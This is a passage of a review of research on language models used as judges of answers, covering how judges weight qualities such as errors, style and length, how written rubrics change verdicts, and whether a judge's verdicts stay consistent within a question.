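The table shows the three properties with the largest weights, in order, for GPT-4-Turbo and for the human voters.

| Scenario | GPT-4-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | no severe errors, clarity, rich information | rich information, length, formatting |
| Communication (chitchat, value judgements) | no severe errors, rich information, no moderate errors | length, friendliness, no severe errors |
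| Creative writing | novelty, no severe errors, constraints | novelty, no severe errors, constraints |
| Daily tasks (planning, recommendations) | constraints, no severe errors, novelty | constraints, novelty, no severe errors |
| Knowledge | no severe errors, clarity, no moderate errors | no severe errors, length, relevance |
| Unsafe requests | no severe errors, correcting mistakes, authoritative tone | no severe errors, relevance, constraints |
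| Code | no severe errors, formatting, novelty | novelty, rich information, length |
| Exam questions | no severe errors, authoritative tone, step-by-step solution | no severe errors, step-by-step solution, authoritative tone |
| Functional writing (emails, reports) | constraints, no severe errors, rich information | constraints, authoritative tone, rich information |
| Language tasks (translation, summaries) | no severe errors, constraints, rich information | no severe errors, constraints, relevance |
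| Other | no severe errors, constraints, novelty | novelty, no severe errors, relevance |

GPT-4-Turbo gives the most weight to the absence of severe errors in eight scenarios and the second most in the other three. The other top properties vary by task, mostly in ways that make sense: novelty leads in creative writing, constraints lead in planning and business prose, and clarity comes second in advice and explanation. For people, the absence of severe errors ranks in the top three in eight scenarios, but not in advice, code or functional writing.

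Averaged over all scenarios, GPT-4-Turbo preferred an answer whose only advantage was fewer severe errors 76.19% of the time, and people preferred it 62.86% of the time. For moderate errors the figures were 58.00% and 52.45%, and for minor errors both were about 50%. People disliked answers that admitted a limitation. When a request revealed an opinion, people most favoured answers that supported it, while GPT-4-Turbo still most favoured answers without severe errors. When a request contained a mistake or a bias, GPT-4-Turbo favoured the answer that corrected it, but correction was not among the three properties people favoured most.

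The averages alone don't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo, because the human votes came from many visitors with different tastes, and pooling them pulls every weight towards zero. The averages for severe errors convert back to weights of about 1.16 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.53 for people, and a judge with GPT-4-Turbo's priorities but much noisier votes could produce the human figure. The rankings are better evidence, since noise that shrinks all the weights equally doesn't change their order. In advice tasks, people ranked length and formatting above the absence of severe errors, and GPT-4-Turbo did not.

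### How far this shows a stable core

The table looks like a fixed core with additions that depend on the task, which would fit a judge with one general aim and weights that vary by task. But the core is only one property, "no severe errors", and what counts as an error depends on the request. A museum visit is an error in the Paris plan only because the visitor had ruled museums out. In an exam answer, the severe error may be a wrong sum, and in a summary, a claim that the original text contradicts. The same weight on "no severe errors" can therefore involve very different demands, much like Geach's "square of".

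Some of the additions also depend more on the individual request than on its category. Li and colleagues fitted separate weights for groups of requests that cut across the scenarios. Among the 1,418 requests with explicit constraints, satisfying the constraints ranked first for both GPT-4-Turbo and people. Among the 121 that expressed feelings, empathy ranked first for both. When the request was unclear, clarifying it ranked first for GPT-4-Turbo. A judge that responds to what each person wants would show this pattern. If GPT-4-Turbo judges this way, the differences between scenarios partly reflect how often each kind of request appears in them.

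But a list of three exaggerates change, because a property may drop out by falling from third place to fourth. If the two answers differ on a property in 200 of a scenario's 400 pairs, the standard error of its weight is about 0.14, ignoring overlap with other properties and the assumptions built into the fit. If the property's estimated probability is 0.57, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.64, which is enough to reorder much of a list.

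The fit also starts from an assumption, called a prior, that each weight is probably close to zero. This prevents wild estimates, but it pulls weights towards zero most strongly for properties that rarely differ between the two answers. Suppose a single property is fitted on its own, and the answer with more of it wins 80% of the pairs in which the two differ. With the prior that Li and colleagues chose, the most probable weight gives that answer a 0.80 − 10/n probability of winning, where n is the number of such pairs. That is 0.75 for 200 pairs but only 0.55 for 40.

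Harmlessness was among GPT-4-Turbo's three lowest-ranked properties in five scenarios, including advice and exam questions, although the paper describes the model as one that emphasises harmlessness. The average answer scored 2.90 out of 3 for harmlessness, so the two answers in a pair can seldom have differed much on it. The low rank may only mean that the data had too few harmful answers to show how much weight the model gives to harmlessness.

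A direct test would correlate GPT-4-Turbo's 29 weights for stories with its 29 weights for code. Li and colleagues calculate such correlations between different models, averaged over the scenarios. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had an average correlation of 0.88 with one another and 0.74 with models below 14 billion. To interpret the correlation between one model's weights on two tasks, a researcher would need to know how strongly weights from one half of the story data correlate with weights from the other half, because sampling error alone keeps even that correlation below 1.

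### What the regression can't separate

GPT-4-Turbo supplied both the verdicts and nearly all the ratings. If it mistakenly identified a severe error in a correct answer, it would mark the answer down in both, and in the regression the shared mistake would look like evidence that errors carry weight. Among the other 31 models, the highest average for severe errors was 65.27%, about 11 points below GPT-4-Turbo's. The gap may exist because GPT-4-Turbo was better at spotting errors, or only because its verdicts agreed with its own ratings.

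The same arrangement lowers the human figure. Suppose that, when an error was real and severe, people chose the better answer 76% of the time, as GPT-4-Turbo did, but that 15% of the ratings pointed to the wrong answer. The measured figure would be 0.85 × 0.76 + 0.15 × 0.24, or about 0.68. Such random mislabelling would account for more than half of the gap between 76% and 63%. Four of the researchers checked the ratings for 50 conversations. They accepted 93.1% of the basic ratings and 85.1% of the individual errors that GPT-4-Turbo had listed, but the whole list of errors for only 75 of 100 answers.

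The regression also has trouble separating correlated properties. In the Paris example, the museum visit breaks a constraint, counts as a moderate error and goes against the visitor's stated preference, so a single fault enters the regression three times. The regression has to divide that fault's effect on the verdict among three properties, and a slightly different sample could change the split. When constraints carry the most weight in daily tasks and severe errors carry the most in knowledge questions, the judge may be responding to much the same thing in both.

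The coding also discards the size of each difference, so one extra severe error counts the same as five. Like any weighted sum, the formula ignores how properties affect one another. Even so, the fitted weights predicted 86.79% of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, 78.12% of the human votes, and about 80% of the verdicts of most other judges. This accuracy shows that the properties together carry much of the information behind a verdict, but the regression may still attribute verdicts to the wrong properties.

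Li and colleagues also tried to use the weights to change scores. They instructed four models to satisfy either the judge's three most favoured properties for the scenario or its three least favoured, then ran AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, aiming for the favoured properties raised win rates by 13 to 32 points. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it changed them by less than 3 points in either direction, while aiming for the least favoured properties lowered them by 0.4 to 28 points. The gains with GPT-4-Turbo may have been so small because a model can't avoid severe errors just by being told to.

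So the weights have some predictive power under a prompt different from the one that produced them. But the instructions for each scenario always used that scenario's own list. An experimenter would have to compare those lists with one general list to find out whether the differences between scenarios matter.

A researcher can avoid most of the measurement problems by setting the differences between options directly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), a model chooses between two options whose descriptions state four attributes as low, medium or high. The regression can use these levels, so nobody has to rate the options. The experiment doesn't cover the judging of answers, though. A judge normally has to assess an essay's clarity from the text, and a judge told that an answer is highly accurate no longer has to find the errors.

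### PROFILE: one factor at a time

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, use a simpler measure in a method they call PROFILE. For each factor, such as length, they take the pairs in which the two answers differ on it and calculate

factor score = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

where C is the number of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with more of the factor, D the number in which it prefers the other answer, and T the number of ties. If a judge prefers the longer answer in 60 pairs and the shorter in 30, and calls 10 a tie, length scores 0.30. The factors are then ranked by score, and the judge's ranking is compared with that of people.

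The study covers summaries of Reddit posts, replies to questions on a forum about academic life, and answers to general questions based on documents. The version published in 2025, *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, lists its tasks as summarisation, instruction following and document-based question answering. People's priorities changed with the task. They favoured summaries that matched the original's intent (0.596) and formality (0.594), and disliked new words. On the academic forum, the top factor was whether the reply answered the question, but it scored only 0.248, so no single factor dominated. For document-based questions, people favoured responses that answered the question and disliked claims that the source didn't support.

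As a judge of summaries, GPT-4o ranked the ten factors much as people did. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.822, which means that 41 of the 45 pairs of factors stand in the same order in both. When the researchers instead had GPT-4o write summaries deserving each score from 1 to 5, and treated the one written for the higher score in each pair as its preference, tau fell to 0.156. The summaries written for higher scores were nearly always longer (length had a factor score of 0.978), so a model's own writing is a poor guide to the standard it applies as a judge.

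PROFILE can also distinguish judges that agree with people about equally often. Two open models, Mixtral and a version of Tulu 2.5, matched people's choices between summaries 52.6% and 51.6% of the time. Mixtral's tau was 0.244 and Tulu 2.5's was 0.511, so Tulu 2.5's priorities were closer to people's even though its choices were not.

Oh and colleagues calculate separate scores for each task, so their method can measure how scores vary by task. But each factor's score ignores every other factor, so it is not the weight the judge gives that factor. For example, if longer summaries contain more facts but longer forum replies don't, a judge that weighs only the number of facts will get a high score for length on summaries and a lower one on forum replies, even though it applies the same standard to both.

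### Letting a program find the qualities

Both methods can find only the qualities that somebody thought to list. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) uses a program to propose the qualities instead. Its judges, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, compared 27,734 pairs of answers from three collections of human preferences.

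The program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns 32 recurring patterns in these differences and reconstructs each difference from only a few of them. GPT-5.1 proposes a description of each pattern based on the five pairs in which it is strongest, such as one answer fulfilling a sensitive request while the other refuses. A smaller model applies the description to 100 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the pattern more closely than chance would explain. The descriptions of 18 of the 32 patterns passed this test.

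For each pattern, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much an answer's probability of winning changes when the pattern favours it instead of the other answer, holding the difference in length constant. All three judges favoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that accepted flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the second kind. People and judges both preferred emotion and empathy to talk of personal growth and resilience, but the judges' preference was stronger by at least seven percentage points. The judges also favoured refusals of some kinds of request more than people did, and GPT-5.1 chose OpenAI's answers more often than people did.

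These patterns explain only a small part of the verdicts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they predicted the three judges' choices at 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a neural network trained on the verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of its 32 features had a description that passed the check. The main text describes the regression as holding the other features constant, but the formula in the appendix adjusts only for length. One pattern's estimated effect may therefore include the effects of others that tend to occur with it, as in PROFILE.

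The general analysis shows little about variation by task, because it pools all the requests. Wedgwood and colleagues also removed requests with an objectively correct answer, reasoning that correctness would decide those verdicts. As a result, the analysis can't compare proofs with stories, and it omits much of the material in which severe errors would appear.

Separate analyses of two Reddit forums used GPT-5.1 as the only judge. On the academic forum, GPT-5.1 favoured long, formal replies, while people tended to favour short, informal ones. On the legal forum, people gave high ratings to automated replies that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. It was also more cautious than people about advice to sue or install surveillance equipment. Each forum has its own set of discovered patterns, so the weights can't be compared directly between forums.

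GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit preferences only about 30% of the time, compared with 70% in the general data and the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5.1 may really favor the opposite of what these forums reward, since people upvote comments for many reasons besides their quality as answers. But a mistake in recording which comment had won would produce the same figure, and it would also reverse the apparent differences between GPT-5.1 and people. Someone should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on it.

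### Newer judges and a larger sample

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the work of Li and colleagues. The researchers collected verdicts from 21 models, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma 4, on 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. Each judge also compared the answers on 87 attributes, one at a time, with the answers shown in both orders. A comparison was treated as usable only if both orders gave the same result. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to each judge's verdicts. In one version, the inputs were that judge's own attribute comparisons. In another, they were the majority result for each attribute, which was the same for every judge.

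The second version removes the circularity in the GPT-4-Turbo results and changes some weights considerably. Weights are scaled so that their average absolute size is 1. The mean weight for a correct final answer fell from 4.29 with the judges' own readings to 3.26 with the majority's, and the penalty for harmfulness fell from 5.71 to 2.54. Correctness and the quality of the answer's strategy still had positive weights for all 19 judges in this analysis, which left out two small models with severe position bias. This fits the earlier finding that errors matter in every scenario, but it shows that different judges share these priorities, not that a single judge keeps them across tasks.

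Beyond that core, the judges differed. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more to empathy than to correctness. With identical inputs, the average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.575. When the researchers split a judge's verdicts in half and fitted each half separately, using that judge's own readings, the two sets of weights correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. Each judge therefore has fairly stable average weights over the whole collection. However, a judge that used one standard for summaries and another for code would also have stable averages if both halves contained the same mixture of tasks.

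Cao and colleagues also fitted weights within each source, but these estimates were much less reliable. The equivalent figure for two halves of one source ranged from 0.78 for MT-Bench down to 0.19 for a test of instruction following with 807 pairs. Low values could come from a judge with no stable standard, or from estimating 87 weights with a few hundred verdicts. Small samples are the likelier cause, because the figures for the whole collection are high. Li and colleagues estimated fewer weights and constrained them more tightly, but 400 conversations per scenario is still a small sample. The correlations that Cao and colleagues report by source compare different judges on the same material, so they don't measure whether one judge changes its weights between summaries and programs.

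Their data help to separate how much weight a judge gives an attribute from how well it detects that attribute. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on which answer had more of a given attribute in 85.9% of usable comparisons. That figure overstates agreement, because only about 22% of the possible comparisons were usable for both judges. When the researchers used a single reading of each attribute, without requiring it to stay the same when the order of the answers changed, the judges agreed on attributes no more often than on winners, about 77% of the time for both. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. Across all 21 models, judges that chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer. Some of their opposite verdicts may therefore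 come from differences in detection, not weight.

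## What happens when the criteria are written into the prompt

A developer who dislikes how a judge weighs different qualities can write the criteria into the prompt. This works only if the judge's verdicts then follow the written criteria instead of its default weighting. Researchers have tested this by adding criteria, removing them, and checking whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its marks on each criterion.

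### Five criteria and one overall verdict

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues rewrote the judging prompt of Arena-Hard-Auto. The standard prompt asks whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, and brings in creativity "when needed". The new prompt lists five criteria:

- Correctness covers accurate facts and obedience to the user's instructions.
- Completeness means that the intended reader gets all the information needed to understand the answer.
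- Safety means responding only to the safe parts of a request.
- Conciseness rules out rambling and unnecessary detail.
- Style calls for varied vocabulary and sentences, creativity, and a friendly, conversational tone.

The judge compares the two answers on each of five criteria and then gives an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues forbade it to use any other criteria and warned it against favouring longer answers, but did not tell it how to prioritise the five.

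Four judges from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored a group of models, many of them versions of Llama-3-8B with different further training. They gave each model an overall score and a score on each criterion. The table shows how closely each criterion's scores followed the overall scores across models, averaged over the judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Standard deviation across judges |
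|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.040 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly reweight the criteria they receive, in favour of style and completeness.

In a second experiment, the researchers made several versions of the top-scoring model's answers, each altered in one way, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them. For the "wrong" version, they changed one important fact in each answer. For example, an answer about building a chatbot now advised the user to make sure that data from PDF files was formatted inconsistently with the other data. The "wrong" version scored 13% lower than the original. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other versions. Scores fell by 8% when the vocabulary was repetitive, 63% when the answers were compressed as much as possible, and 96% when the tone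 was rude and sarcastic.

The 63% loss is the hardest result to reconcile with the written criteria, which include conciseness. But the compression instructions also had GPT-4o-mini remove helpful tips and code comments, so the short answers may have been less complete. The penalty for sarcasm is consistent with the prompt's criterion of a friendly tone, but its size looks wrong compared with the penalty for a false statement.

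However, the alterations differed in size and in how easy they were to notice. Sarcasm affects a whole answer, while a judge can miss one changed fact in a long list of advice. In the weighted-sum model, a loss reflects a quality's weight multiplied by the difference the judge perceives, and the experiment controls neither. A developer can't rely on GPT-4o-mini to penalize errors under this prompt, but the figures don't show that it gives tone seven times the weight of truth.

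Feuer and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's marks for correctness. They compared three models before and after preference training. One model's Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its score on knowledge tests with known answers fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The other two also gained on Arena-Hard-Auto and lost between one and two points on the knowledge tests. A model can evidently win many more comparisons while its knowledge declines slightly, although the knowledge tests and the benchmark use different questions.

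Finally, Feuer and colleagues changed parts of the benchmark one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Changing the judge's instructions or the baseline model had a larger effect than swapping in questions from non-technical forums. They think the small effect of subject matter could be a problem for medicine, law and creative writing. Although the written instructions affected the results, the judges didn't weigh the criteria as a reader might expect.

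### From scores of models to single verdicts

The correlation of 0.999 for style does not necessarily contradict the regressions of Li, Zhou and colleagues, in which the absence of severe errors usually carried the most weight. The correlation was measured across whole models, whereas the regressions estimated how much each factor mattered in single verdicts.

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions, and a judge compares their answers with those of a baseline model that makes no severe errors. Each model makes a severe error on 20 questions, and the judge rejects all of those answers. On the other 80 questions the judge decides by style, and the models win 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Their overall win rates are 24%, 40% and 56%. Across the models, the overall win rate is perfectly correlated with style, and correctness can't explain any of the differences because all three make the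 same number of severe errors. But a regression on the 300 individual verdicts would give severe errors a very large weight, because an answer that contains one always loses.

A quality can also correlate highly with the overall score when it has little weight in the judgment. The models in the study ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. A model that is better in general will tend to lead on style, completeness and correctness together, so all three will correlate with the overall score whichever of them the judge gives weight to. The figure for safety is hard to interpret because most of the models had nearly identical scores, as they did for harmlessness in the regressions.

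The marks for each criterion are not independent measurements either, because the judge writes them in the same reply as its overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues applied factor analysis, a method that explains many correlated scores by a few underlying factors, to GPT-4o's marks in 12,000 comparisons. The published results imply a correlation of about 0.81 between its marks for correctness and for style. Well-written answers may be more correct, or a good impression on one criterion may raise the marks on others, which psychologists call a halo effect. If there is a halo effect, the mark for style partly reflects the judge's opinion of correctness, so the style mark's near-perfect correlation with the overall score isn't only due to style.

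Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, followed this up with single verdicts. They used the same five criteria and asked how well a judge's marks on them predict its overall verdict, when both are on a scale of 1 to 5:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The b's are the weights that fit best across all the judge's verdicts. A second version of the formula adds squares and products of the marks so that, for example, style could count for more in a correct answer. The table shows how much of the variation in overall verdicts the better version left unexplained.

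| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The squares and products explained only two to four percentage points more than the simple sum, so interactions of this kind accounted for little of what the simple sum missed. When the researchers turned the verdicts into a ranking of models, the same five criteria explained essentially 100% of the variation, because averaging over hundreds of questions had removed nearly everything in the verdicts that the criteria didn't explain.

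Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained variation as a failure to apply the rubric, and warn that the resulting rankings may be largely noise. But some of the variation may come from the judge following its instructions. In their 2025 prompt, they ask the judge to think, before giving its overall verdict, about how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that did so would weight style differently for a poem than for a program, but the formula allows only one set of weights for all the questions.

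To see how much reweighting by task could matter, suppose a judge goes entirely by style on half the questions and entirely by correctness on the other half, with no randomness. If its marks for style and correctness vary equally and are uncorrelated, the best single formula explains half of the variation. If they correlate at 0.81, as GPT-4o's did, it explains about 90%. Reweighting by task could account for a good part of the 26% of variation left unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, but probably not for the 90% left unexplained for DeepSeek, unless DeepSeek's marks were much less correlated.

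Missing data also contributed. When DeepSeek ran without reasoning on two of the sets of models, the program found no mark in 13% to 17% of cases and recorded "no preference" instead. For GPT-4o-mini this happened in fewer than one case in a thousand. All these judges are also small or old by the standards of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The method will stay useful for longer. Fitting separate weights for each kind of question would show how much of the remainder comes from deliberate reweighting.

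### Where a written criterion changes verdicts

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested criteria that differ by task. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs each question with one good answer and three worse ones. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 and passes only if the good answer scores strictly higher than the other three. The ordinary prompt lists the same six qualities as MT-Bench's default prompt. Lail and Markham added one sentence to it for each category and fixed the wording before collecting any data.

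With GPT-5.4 as the judge, adding criteria to the prompt raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. Mathematics gained 12.0 points from a sentence about valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. Safety gained 3.3 points from a sentence about refusing harmful requests and avoiding dangerous content. These two categories contain about a third of the questions but account for roughly two thirds of the overall gain.

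The gain in safety may have come from the new sentence mentioning harmlessness, which the six general qualities leave out. The gain is small, perhaps because GPT-5.4 already penalised harmful answers. The gain in mathematics is harder to explain, because "accuracy" was already on the list. The sentence may have led the judge to give correctness more weight relative to depth and creativity. It may also have prompted the judge to check each step and so find more errors. Lail and Markham had switched off the model's reasoning mode, so a reminder to check could have helped more than usual. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving the judge a correct solution to compare the answers with, then testing it with and without the sentence. Any gain from the sentence would then more likely come from the change in weight.

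Some of the improvement came from breaking ties. The share of questions with a tie fell from 20.4% to 17.4%, a drop as large as the gain in accuracy. But when GPT-5.4 scored each answer eight times and the researchers averaged the scores, ties were rare, and adding the criteria still raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6%. So at least part of the improvement came from the judge changing which answer it ranked first. Averaging alone raised accuracy by 9.8 points, so random variation in GPT-5.4's scores reduced its accuracy more than the missing criteria did.

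The change is much larger when the prompt contains the answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded all the answers. The rubrics contained the official answer and, where the examiners published them, criteria with defined levels. With the rubrics, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges accounted for only 0.2%. The stronger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores.

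Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. When the judges had only the official answer, their reliability (intraclass correlation) was 0.888. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628. Scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and the judges distinguished less sharply between the answers.

The official answer probably works by improving detection. A judge that has it can compare two texts instead of solving the problem. GPT-4 similarly made fewer mistakes on MT-Bench's mathematics questions when its prompt included a solution. This explains why a cheap judge can do as well as an expensive one. Lin had no human graders, so the evidence that the scores are right comes from two artificial answer sheets. A blank sheet got zero every time, and a sheet of official answers got 99% of full marks on average. These checks rule out gross mistakes, but the judges could still share a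 misjudgment of answers between those extremes.

### Where it changes little

In Lin's experiment, removing the criteria and levels from the rubric but keeping the official answer had almost no effect. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without them, and scores rose by 1.6% of full marks. When a judge has the official answer, describing in detail what deserves three points or four apparently adds little.

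This finding doesn't extend easily to writing. Eight of the 24 questions, all essays or translations, have no official answer. In a separate grouping by published guidance, six questions had at most a reference answer, and most of these called for free writing. The judges gave nearly everyone the same mark on these six. The answers' average scores had a standard deviation of 4.3% of full marks, compared with 22% to 28% for the other questions. Specific criteria might have spread the marks out. But the essays may also have been about equally good, and Lin's comparison can't rule that out because it is between different questions.

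On RewardBench 2, the extra sentences made no clear difference in three categories. In two of them, factual accuracy and staying on topic, the results changed by less than the margin of error of about four points. Lail and Markham's overall figure implies an average gain of around two points for these two categories, so a small benefit is possible. The general prompt already mentioned accuracy and relevance. A reminder to look for false claims is also of limited use if the judge can't identify them.

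The third category tests whether answers obey precise constraints. Accuracy there fell from 34.0% to 32.1%, a difference well within chance for 159 questions. The added instruction was to check every explicit constraint, but this doesn't make the judge any better at counting words when a user asks for exactly 120. Averaging eight scores with the same instruction in the prompt raised accuracy to 48.8%, so much of the difficulty lay in unreliable scoring.

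Medicine provides the most direct comparison of rankings with and without written criteria. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer questions that practising doctors had submitted to a clinical search service. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. In the main condition, each judge first scored the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. For 100 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers on overall quality, with no criteria in the prompt.

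Judges made the same choice with the rubric as without it for 91.5% of pairs, and chose the same best answer 87.1% of the time. They put all eight answers in the same order in only 16.1% of cases. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so a disagreement rate of 8.5% reverses only two or three of them, but that is enough to change the full order. Ansari and colleagues conclude that removing the rubric only reshuffles answers that are close in quality. The judges also preferred their own answers about as strongly without the rubric as with it.

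But the 91.5% agreement partly reflects the choice of models. The two Qwen models usually came near the bottom, and 12 of the 28 pairs matched a Qwen model with one of the other six. If the two conditions always agreed on those 12, they agreed on about 85% of the remaining 16. A judge that ranked the same answers twice with the same prompt would also reverse some pairs, and the comparison doesn't separate these reversals from the effect of the criteria.

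The rubric also constrained the judges only weakly, because Ansari and colleagues told them to rank by "overall clinical judgment" and didn't require the ranking to follow the scores. Their result shows that scoring answers on five criteria first hardly changes how a judge ranks them, perhaps because it would have applied those criteria anyway. A ranking calculated directly from the scores could differ more. It isn't yet known whether the rubric improved the rankings, since the doctors' review of the answers is incomplete.

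A judge can become stricter while its rankings stay the same. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether each of 600 answers was accurate. Detailed prompts rarely affected how often the judges were right, but they lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points. Both results could hold if the stricter judges wrongly accepted fewer answers but wrongly rejected more. A developer who uses a judge to pick the better of two answers might not notice this shift, but one who uses it to decide which answers pass would see many more failures.

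### One text, two readings

Even when a judge applies a written criterion consistently, it may not apply it as people do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human raters one criterion at a time, using 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks. The main language-model judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The paper also compared them with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation. All the judges received identical criteria.

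Some criteria needed only a yes or no, such as whether a chemistry answer contained a particular point. The three language models matched the human label in 76% to 79% of cases on chemistry and 70% to 80% on health advice. Other criteria required choosing a level on a scale. On essays by English learners, the models chose the labelled level only 14% to 30% of the time, while a human rater matched the rounded average of the other raters 51% of the time. The percentages for essays and chemistry aren't directly comparable, because a scale with more levels has more possible wrong answers.

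For the criteria with levels, Rao and Callison-Burch therefore also used a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The table shows the average agreement of Jev and the three language models with each other and with the human labels, for four of the seven datasets.

| Material | Judges with one another | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 |
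| Assistants' replies | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Long answers to general questions | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Replies in conversations on set topics | 0.65 | 0.53 |

In all seven sets, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human raters. The written criteria may have helped give the judges a common standard, but that standard differed from the raters'. The judges also rated answers lower than the raters did in six of the seven sets.

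Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions could produce this pattern. An experienced marker of learners' essays may know how many mistakes a good essay can contain, even if the written criterion doesn't include this. Differences in procedure could also contribute, since the raters had each benchmark's own instructions while the judges read versions the researchers had prepared. The researchers also rounded up average human ratings that fell halfway between levels, which affected 46.8% of the essay labels. The Decider still chose the labelled essay level 47% to 51% of the time, so a judge can come close to human marking from the same criteria.

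Adding more judges may not correct the errors. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. Reading the whole rubric at once, reasoning for longer, or using a more expensive model from the same company did not change the study's main conclusions.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) recommends changing the rubric and rating scale to make a benchmark more reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give similar scores. It reports that this is cheaper than adding questions or judges. But a developer who rewrites a criterion until the judges agree may get a more reliable benchmark and still need people to check whether the judges are applying the criterion as intended.

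## Whether a judge keeps one standard within a single question

A judge that judges mathematics by accuracy and advice by clarity may be adapting to what each task needs. But if it also switches from accuracy to clarity between two pairs of answers to the same question, the task can't explain that switch, and its switches between tasks may be just as arbitrary. Researchers test for this by having a judge compare several answers to one question and checking whether its verdicts are consistent with one another.

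### How verdicts can fail to fit together

Suppose three answers to one question deserve these marks out of 3.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The judge picks A over B because A is more accurate, B over C because B is clearer, and C over A because C is shorter. Each verdict rests on a real advantage, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking of the three answers fits them all. This is situational preference, because a different quality decides each pair. A judge that added up the marks with fixed weights would not produce the cycle. If accuracy counted double, A would total 9, B 8 and C 7, so A would beat both of the others.

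A judge can also produce a cycle without changing its criteria. Suppose it always picks the answer that leads on more of the three qualities, however small the leads are. A leads B on accuracy and brevity, B leads C on accuracy and clarity, and C leads A on clarity and brevity. Following this one rule throughout produces the same cycle.

Ties can also prevent a consistent ranking even when the judge's standard stays the same. Suppose a judge values three answers at 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8 and calls a tie whenever the gap is below 0.5. It will tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but prefer the third to the first. These verdicts contradict one another if a tie means equal quality.

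### The Sage tests

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sage, a test of judges that needs no human verdicts. It has 650 questions, most of them from five categories of RewardBench 2 and the rest from real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs. The judge compares every pair in both orders under MT-Bench's default prompt, giving 30 verdicts per question.

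Sage has two measures. Intra-pair instability is the share of the 15 pairs whose verdict changes when the answers swap places. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. If the judge in the example above gives the same verdicts in both orders, the first measure is 0. The second is 2, because reversing the verdict on C and A in both orders leaves the ranking A, B, C.

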